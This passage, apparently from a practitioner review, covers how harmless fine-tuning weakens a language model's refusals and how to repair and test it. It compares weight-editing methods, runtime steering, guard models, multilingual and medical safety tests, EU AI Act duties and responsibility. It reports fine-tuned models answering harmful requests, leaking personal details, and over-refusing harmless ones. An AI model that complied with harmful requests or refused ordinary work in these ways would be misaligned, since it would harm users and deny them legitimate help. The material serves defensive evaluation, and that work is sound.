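| Starting model | – | 87.0 | 96.0 | 52.5 | – |
| Fine-tuned | – | 57.5 | 81.5 | 50.6 | – |
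| Task arithmetic | 0.2 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 50.0 | 2.9 |
| RESTA | 0.3 | 60.0 | 76.5 | 46.5 | 16.6 |
| SafeMERGE | threshold 0.95 | 72.0 | 92.0 | 53.1 | 4.3 |

SafeMERGE recovered about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench and nearly three quarters on AdvBench, without reducing medical accuracy. Task arithmetic matched SafeMERGE on HarmBench but not on AdvBench. RESTA made little difference on HarmBench, reduced refusals on AdvBench and lowered accuracy by 4 points.

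The right strength can't be copied from another project. Djuhera and colleagues found that SafeMERGE worked best with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, but the clinical model needed 0.95, which replaces more of the fine-tuned layers. In a separate run, Seth and colleagues applied task arithmetic at full strength to add refusals, but the edit damaged the model so badly that it lost most of the refusals it still had. The model then refused only 13.5% of harmful requests and answered 20.7% of the medical questions correctly, which is worse than guessing among four options.

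Each edit takes seconds, so a customiser can try strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and spend the time on testing. It is best to choose the strength on one set of requests and measure the result on another, because the highest of several scores on one test is partly due to luck. Seth and colleagues ran each method once and give no over-refusal rate for the clinical models, which is an important gap given SafeMERGE's record with ordinary instructions.

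Their other case study shows how a general repair can miss a harm specific to the model's field. They fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. A weight repair raised the rate to 93.5%, an apparent full recovery. But on prompts about fair lending, fine-tuning had raised the share of answers that cited attributes such as sex or religion from 66.7% to 95.8%, and the repair lowered it only to 91.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test of just 24 prompts, in which case the repair changed only one answer.

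Seth and colleagues also tried task arithmetic on models with different amounts of damage, and averaged refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on code had cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%, and the repair raised it to 68.0%. Maths training had lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate only from 80.3% to 77.5%, and the repair raised it to 96.7%. The repair could push a model above its original refusal rate because the safety direction came from additional preference training. A rate this far above the original may mean that the model refuses too readily, which tests on harmful requests alone cannot show.

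Further training with an unlearning method raised the badly damaged code model's refusal rate to 99.1%. Unlearning makes selected harmful answers less likely while trying to preserve selected good ones. It requires examples of both and far more compute than an edit.

### SafeLoRA and task skill

Any repair that undoes part of fine-tuning may also undo part of what the model learned. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured this for SafeLoRA on the four models and verifiable datasets from their main study. The table shows their results on maths and science, using the version of both methods with the best task accuracy.

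| Model and task | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: harmful | SafeLoRA: accuracy | SafeLoRA: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths | 35.8 | 11.2 | 32.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 68.5 | 6.9 | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 72.8 | 8.5 | 79.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 76.8 | 7.0 | 81.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.4 | 10.8 | 47.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1 | 3.6 | 69.9 | 6.7 |
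| Qwen3-4B, science | 75.3 | 14.2 | 76.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7 | 5.7 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

On maths, SafeLoRA made all four models safer and both Qwen models more accurate. On science, it left the two 8-billion-parameter models less accurate and more harmful than ordinary LoRA did. On true-or-false questions, it made none of the models noticeably safer.

The comparison uses the most accurate version for each method, so the two versions can differ in adapter size, number of epochs and accuracy. Part of each gap may therefore come from the choice of version. Someone repairing a single finished model should compare that model's scores before and after the edit.

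SafeLoRA helped with the models that, after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, had answered harmful requests with a single letter. It reduced these incoherent answers, particularly in the Llama models, presumably because it removed some of the habit they had learned from the task.

### Using the safety signal that remains

Bach and colleagues designed a repair around the idea that fine-tuning displaces safe behaviour. It makes harmful texts less probable while allowing the loss on ordinary task examples to rise by no more than 0.1. With *g* for the gradient of the loss on harmful texts and H for the curvature of the task loss, the change in the weights is

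$$\Delta\theta=H^{-1}g$$

If the task loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and *g* is the same in both, the repair moves the model 100 times further in the second direction, where a step of the same size raises the task loss less. Since H is too large to calculate for a whole model, the method approximates it and works only on the LoRA weights.

Fine-tuning on Dolly raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-response rate from 1.4% to 25.5%. SafeLoRA reduced it to 11.0% and the curvature method to 3.0%, with almost the same loss on Dolly. But the repair was less effective when the researchers made each answer start with a few words that were not a refusal. The repaired model then gave harmful answers 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the fine-tuned model and 47.4% for the starting one.

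Chhabra and colleagues developed a repair that needs no training at all. SPECTRA starts by finding a "refusal direction", **r**, in the starting model. This is the average internal activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. It then edits one layer of the fine-tuned model so that the layer's output *h* becomes

$$h'=h+\alpha\left(\mathbf{r}^{\top}\Pi h\right)\mathbf{r}$$

Here Π keeps only the directions that are most active when the model processes harmful requests. Suppose α is 0.1 and **r** has length 1. The edit then adds 0.5 for a harmful request that produces a value of 5 along the refusal direction after this filtering, but only 0.02 for a harmless request that produces 0.2. SPECTRA amplifies a signal that the fine-tuned model still has. In a medical version of Llama-2, that signal had lost roughly a quarter of its strength.

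SPECTRA was tested on five publicly available fine-tuned models. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful, both for 100 plain requests from AdvBench and for requests specific to each model's field.

| Model | Plain: before repair | Plain: after | Field: before repair | Field: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 0 | 0 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, law | 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 6.5 |
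| Llama-2-7B, finance | 0 | 0 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, medical | 1 | 0 | 20.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, finance | 21 | 0 | 71.8 | 7.0 |

Only the Gemma finance model had clearly stopped refusing plain requests, so most of the general improvement appeared in tests with disguised requests or altered decoding. The results on medical, legal and financial requests are more useful to someone customising a model, because SPECTRA achieved them without any safety data from those fields. The study does not report the starting models' rates of harmful responses to these requests, so some of the harmful behaviour may have existed before fine-tuning.

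False refusals of ordinary Alpaca instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, far less than with SafeMERGE. But these instructions rarely sound dangerous, and a test such as XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, would be harder. Scores on field-specific tests rose or fell by about 3 points or less, but the Gemma finance model lost 5 points on a general reading test.

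Chhabra and colleagues credit the filter Π for this precision, though it was fairly loose, keeping between half and three quarters of all directions. They also had to tune α and the number of directions for each model, so SPECTRA may avoid retraining, but it still needs a round of testing for every model a company repairs.

### Protection while the model is running

A customiser who can't edit the weights, or doesn't trust the edit, can add protection when the model is used. The easiest option is a safety prompt, an instruction in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, recommend fine-tuning without this prompt and adding it only when the model is in use.

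Leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it only when the model is in use keeps the prompt's association with refusing intact, although developers usually try to match training to use. If every training record at the phone repair shop began with the safety prompt, the model would learn to follow that prompt with answers about forms, and the association could weaken. The shop has to leave the prompt out from the start, so this method can't repair a model already trained with it. A safety prompt can also cause over-refusal, as Llama-2's original system prompt did on XSTest.

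A second, safer model can also guide the fine-tuned one as it writes. Some methods mix the two models' probabilities for each token, which can ruin a specialised model's answers. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tried this with a maths model, and its accuracy fell from 79.0% to 27.7% when one general-purpose model guided it. In most of the wrong answers, the maths model had reached the right number, but the guide made it keep writing and the scoring program picked up a later number.

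Their own method, CREST, steers internal activations instead:

1. The specialised model writes the first few tokens of its answer, 15 for code and maths.
2. A detector compares its activations with those from earlier safe and unsafe answers. If the answer looks safe, the model continues unaided.
3. Otherwise, the second model supplies a direction from the unsafe beginning towards a safe reply. A matrix fitted on 100 prompts translates this direction into the first model's activations.
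4. CREST adds the direction for the next 50 tokens, then stops.

CREST, with Llama-3.1-8B as the guide, cut the share of insecure programs from a coding model from 18% to 14%. The reported gain of 22.2% is this 4-point fall divided by the original 18%. The test used 351 coding prompts, so the fall could be due to chance if the two scores are treated as independent. Gan and colleagues attribute the coding model's insecure programs to its specialisation, but their main results do not include the general model it came from. A maths model's score for responding appropriately on XSTest rose from 92% to 96%, and a medical model's refusal rate for unsafe requests stayed at 99%.

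Task scores hardly changed, but answers took 1.3 times as long. The company also has to keep a second model available, which in these tests was larger than the model it guided. In addition, the company needs access to the guided model's activations, which closed fine-tuning services generally don't provide.

Safety prompts and steering leave the damage in the weights. If a colleague copies the model to another server without the prompt or the steering code, the copy will answer harmful requests as readily as before. Anyone who fine-tunes the model again also starts from the damaged version. A company that shares its model's weights can't ensure that later users keep either protection, so it needs to repair the weights themselves.

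## Deciding whether a fine-tuned model is safe to release

Fine-tuning and repair both change the weights that the developer tested, so a customiser needs new safety results for the finished model. The choice of tests matters too, because the same model can become safer on one test and less safe on another.

### Conflicting results from 100 models

In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models. Some were medical and legal models already in wide use, and others were controlled adaptations of open models, which the researchers tested alongside the starting versions. They used general safety tests and tests for particular fields.

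Benign fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, but in no consistent direction. Models frequently improved on some tests and got worse on others. The medical and legal models show the variety a buyer faces, but their makers used many different methods, so the controlled adaptations are better evidence that fine-tuning itself causes the changes.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found such disagreement between tests in a single Llama model. This disagreement would let a company report whichever test favours its product. Khan and colleagues conclude that tests of the starting model miss practical sources of harm, and that anyone who customises it needs to test again in the setting where people will use the model.

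Results look more consistent when researchers measure only refusals. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned 16 models with LoRA for one epoch on harmless data and averaged each model's refusal rate over seven test sets. Fifteen refused less often than before fine-tuning. The size of the drop depended on both the model and the field, so they advise measuring each version that a company deploys.

### Medical models

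In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) simulated a robot working in a patient's room. They gave 72 language models 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. Each model either refused or chose actions for the robot. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

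Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general models in the same test. Seven had a lower violation rate than their general counterparts, and the average difference was 3.4 percentage points in favour of the medical models, which could easily be due to chance. But there were consistent differences between products. The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. Knowing that a model was fine-tuned for medicine is therefore not enough to predict how its safety will change.

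A fine-tuned model may be safer than its starting model and still not be safe enough to release. All 17 Llama models in the test had violation rates above 60%, averaging 80.7%. In Cao and colleagues' chat tests, by contrast, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. Nakao and Takemoto found that models refused plausible-sounding instructions, such as adjusting a medical device, less often than openly destructive ones. A hospital that relied on a general refusal test could badly underestimate this risk.

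Adding a safety reminder to the prompts of the 17 models with the highest violation rates lowered their average violation rate from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, the smaller MedGemma model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, which made it useless as an attendant. A company that adds a safety prompt after a failed test has to repeat the tests with harmless instructions as well as those with harmful ones.

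Many safety tests use a single message, but patients ask follow-up questions. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in Japanese over three turns of conversation. It compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were derived from, on a score where higher is safer. The 8-billion-parameter medical model scored 4.50, compared with 5.60 for the original, and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 4.85, compared with 6.40. Several medical models scored below 4.0 by the third turn.

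Fine-tuned models need a separate test for bias. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and a medically fine-tuned version of it on 40 pairs of cases, where the two cases in each pair differed in the patient's demographic details. The fine-tuned model made biased judgments in 13 pairs and Qwen3-8B in 6. With so few pairs, the gap could be due to chance, but it is large enough that a clinic should run a bigger test before releasing the model.

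An automatic judge also needs checking in the field where the company will use it. Shi and colleagues had clinicians label a sample of the answers their judge model had scored for patient safety. The clinicians and the judge agreed on 88.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. The company can do the same with a few hundred of its own model's answers, and have an expert read those closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

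### Customer service and private data

In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh fine-tuned chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of booking-support messages. They trained one version on messages with personal details removed, one with the details kept, and one with the details kept but the two speakers' roles swapped. They then sent the models harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and philosophical questions unrelated to bookings.

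The starting models strongly refused an average of 42.6% of the harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the average fell to single digits, and the models moved towards harmful compliance. The damage was worst in models whose training data included personal details. More than 10% of their responses to the harmful requests were harmful and also leaked personal details. They also revealed identifying details when answering the philosophical questions.

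Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore refusals. Choudhari and Singh recommend thoroughly removing personal details as a safety measure in its own right. This is worth doing, but a company that does it still has to test refusals, because refusals weakened across the models and the personal details made an existing problem worse.

A fine-tuned model can also start mishandling private information even when it doesn't leak personal details from its training data. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned on emotional support conversations and then stopped respecting people's boundaries in unrelated situations. The study found that this could happen while other safety properties and general skills stayed intact. A support assistant with access to customer accounts therefore needs at least two privacy tests, one for repeating personal details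 from its training data and one for sharing details from the current customer's account with the wrong person.

### Testing in the language of use

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless training examples in English and translated them into eight other languages, including Portuguese, Hindi and Irish. They fine-tuned six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on each language, with three random seeds. They tested 357 models in total, including the starting models and extra runs with other settings. Native speakers checked the translations of the 440 SORRY-Bench requests.

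A company that tests a fine-tuned model only in English could conclude that it has become safer, even if it has become more harmful in another language. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B in English hardly changed its harmful-response rate, and fine-tuning it in other languages generally lowered the rate on English requests. But after fine-tuning in Portuguese, the model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

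Compliance with harmful requests did not always rise. Llama-3.2-3B complied with more English ones after fine-tuning in any of the nine languages, but its compliance with requests in the fine-tuning language rose for only half of the languages. The smallest Qwen model complied less often after most runs, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests, so it may have become a worse model. Starting rates were usually lower outside English, so a fourfold rise there was a smaller absolute increase than it would have been from a higher rate. Hawkins and colleagues chose a high learning rate to explore the risks, but they also found changes at a lower one.

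A model's task score can improve even as fine-tuning damages its safety training. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports fine-tuning a multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, to write one-sentence news summaries. Its summarising score improved by 8.2 points, while its harmful-response rate in Korean rose by 4.5 percentage points. In a separate experiment, ordinary instruction training raised the Korean rate by 14.1 percentage points. Random weight changes of the same size caused no detectable rise, so the damage came from what the model had learned and not merely from the size of the change.

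The company can start by translating a test set automatically, but a native speaker should check the translated requests. The company should also read a sample of the answers in the original language. Hawkins and colleagues translated the answers back into English before a judge model evaluated them. This is usually good enough to tell a refusal from compliance, but it could miss subtler problems.

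### Safety filters

Some companies plan to release an imperfect model behind a guard model, a separate model that classifies requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning can damage the guard model in the same way. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%.

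The test used only 20 harmful prompts, so these falls are from 17 refusals to none and from 7 to 1. It also detected refusals by keyword, although a guard model normally outputs a label. WildGuard's low starting score suggests that the test was a poor measure of how well the model classifies requests. Training may simply have broken Granite Guardian. Afterwards, none of its outputs were refusals or harmful answers, and by the study's measures its internal activations no longer separated harmful prompts from harmless ones at all.

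The experiment trained the classifier on general instructions, whereas a company would more likely use labelled requests from its own field. The result is still a good reason to test a customised filter separately, using its real output format and requests with known labels. The company should then test the filter and the main model together, because customers will use the combination. It should not use the filter to score the release test, because the filter would miss the same kinds of harm there.

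### Agents that write code or take actions

*Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents* argues that fine-tuning an agent on a company's code, or changing which tools it may use, can bring back unsafe behaviour even while the agent's coding improves. The paper reports no measurements. It proposes testing the agent's safety, usefulness and tool use, and how easily people can check its work, before and after customisation.

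It also recommends reporting how much safe behaviour the fine-tuned model keeps in each category. Suppose a starting model handles 200 tests safely, 180 in chat and 20 with tools. If the fine-tuned model still passes all the chat tests but only half of the tool tests, it has kept 95% of the safe behaviour overall but only 50% with tools, which it could use to delete files. A company deploying a coding agent should base its decision on the figure for tools.

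### Setting limits in advance

The phone repair shop in the earlier example now serves customers in English and Portuguese, and its model can issue refunds. Before testing, the shop lists the failures that matter and sets two limits for each. The first caps the failure rate, because a fine-tuned model can be unacceptable even if it is no worse than the starting model. The second caps how much the rate can rise above the starting model's, because a large rise suggests damage that may extend to requests outside the test.

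The shop should compare these limits with the upper end of each 95% confidence range, which allows for sampling error. The results might look like this:

| Test | Failures, at most (%) | Limit (%) | Rise, at most (points) | Limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in English | 6.5 | 8 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Harmful requests in Portuguese | 12.4 | 8 | 9.6 | 3 |
| Improper refunds | 2.5 | 3 | 1.1 | 2 |
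| Private details revealed | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused | 7.2 | 10 | 2.1 | 3 |

The five failure figures average 5.9%, which sounds acceptable, but the model fails because it exceeds both limits in Portuguese. The shop could repair it and test again, or release it in English only if it can reliably keep Portuguese speakers from using it. (A chatbot on a public website probably can't.)

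The figure for private details comes from 300 tests in which the model revealed none, but a model that reveals them about 1% of the time could still pass all 300. If a 1% failure rate would be too dangerous, the shop needs more tests or a technical barrier, such as denying the model access to the data.

No research establishes the right limits for every company. A medical assistant should have a stricter limit on dangerous advice than a tool that sorts film reviews, and even a small failure rate will produce many failures in a product with millions of users. Setting limits early prevents anyone from loosening them after seeing an impressive task score.

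tianpan.co's *The Fine-Tune That Erased the Alignment You Inherited* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, proposes a stricter rule in which any drop in the safety score blocks the release. Taken literally, this would block nearly half of all models whose safety had not changed, since their scores would fall slightly by chance. The post's advice on organisation is more useful. It recommends that someone other than the training team run the safety tests, and that one named person have the authority to stop a release. In the author's experience, the training, safety, platform and compliance teams each own part of the product, and nobody answers for the finished model.

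### Testing again after each change

A passing result applies only to the tested version of the model, with the same system prompt, tools and filters. The company should record all of these with the result and check that the weights on its servers are the ones it tested. It should run the full set of tests again after further training or after converting the model to lower precision.

Repeated fine-tuning is easy to arrange. According to Microsoft's documentation, for example, customers can fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned. If the shop retrains every month and compares each version only with the previous one, a limit of 3 points per round would allow a rise of 15 points after five rounds. It should therefore keep the original model's answers and compare every new version with those too.

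### What fine-tuning services check

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, but Microsoft has continued to sell fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud service. The models it has listed for fine-tuning include GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-Large.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. The first screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. The second runs after training. It holds simulated conversations with the model and looks for the same kinds of content. If the model exceeds Microsoft's threshold, the customer can't deploy it. Customers can't change the thresholds. When a customer pauses a job, Microsoft also runs a safety evaluation before making the partly trained version available.

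This check is a useful minimum that protects customers who would not have thought to test. But its categories leave out private data, fraud and bad medical advice. Microsoft records only whether the model is deployable, so a customer whose model passes doesn't learn how close it came to failing or how it compares with the starting model.

On Microsoft's fine-tuning service, ordinary users can train a model but only those with an owner's role can deploy it, so a customer could use these access rules to require separate approval before deployment. Services such as Tinker leave more of these decisions to the customer.

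### When EU law treats the customiser as a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explained when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. According to PYMNTS, this happens only if the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

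The guidelines' main test is whether the customisation uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the customiser can't know or estimate that amount, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

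Ordinary customisation uses far less compute than this threshold. Training all the weights takes roughly the same compute per token in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so if a developer pretrained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a customiser would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. Five passes through 8,000 examples of Alpaca's average length come to about 5 million tokens, a millionth of that amount. Even the 200 billion tokens that Thomson Reuters used would be only 4% of the amount needed.

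The threshold is only a guide. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission will assess significant changes case by case, though it expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. A customiser who does become a provider has duties only for the modification, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. If the original developer fine-tunes its model further, the result always counts as the same model.

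These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement period began a year later. Mayer Brown (2026) mentions guidelines dated 18 July 2026 on the scope of the general-purpose rules. The date may be a misprint, since the original guidelines are dated exactly a year earlier, but a company near the threshold should check the Commission's current text.

The amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much safety a model has lost, since training on as few as 100 harmless examples can undo most of its refusals. The computing threshold may be a reasonable way to decide who has to write technical documentation for a new general-purpose model, but falling below it is not evidence that the customised model is safe.

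A customiser can also have duties because of what its product does. For example, the AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, whoever trained the underlying model. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission published draft guidance in May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk.

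### Licences and terms of use

Open-weight licences generally leave the risk with whoever customises the model. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify them but provides no warranty. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also disclaims warranties and requires users to follow a policy that lists prohibited uses. A customiser who relies on the developer's safety results therefore has little contractual protection if the fine-tuned model behaves differently.

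Terms of use can also help a company choose tests. HEx-PHI covers uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, so it checks for many of the answers that would violate those policies. A company's promises to its own customers, such as never giving legal advice, need separate tests.

### Who should be responsible

The strongest reason to hold the customiser responsible is that only the customiser knows the final weights, the system prompt, the tools and the product's users, and only the customiser can delay the release. Holding the developer of an open-weight model responsible for every derivative might also discourage it from releasing weights at all.

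The argument against making customisers responsible for safety testing is that many can't do it well. Hawkins and colleagues needed native speakers of eight languages and Shi and colleagues needed clinicians, and a repair shop with five employees has neither. The developer chose the safety training and usually keeps the data private. If customisers carried all the responsibility, developers would have less reason to make safety training that survives fine-tuning. Customisers also want to launch their products, and the conflicting results in Khan and colleagues' study show how easily they could find a test that their model passes.

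In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) advised policymakers to focus on overseeing downstream use, sharing information and reducing risk for both open and closed models. They noted that no existing method was guaranteed to prevent harmful customisation.

Dividing the work would answer most of the objections. The customiser would make the release decision and test for harms specific to its product. The developer would publish its general test prompts and settings, the starting model's answer to each prompt, and the results of a few trial fine-tuning runs, so that customisers could make a fair comparison cheaply. Fine-tuning services would run a basic safety test on every model and give customers the actual scores. A small business would then have perhaps a few hundred field-specific tests to write and check, which is a reasonable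 amount of work for releasing a model to the public.
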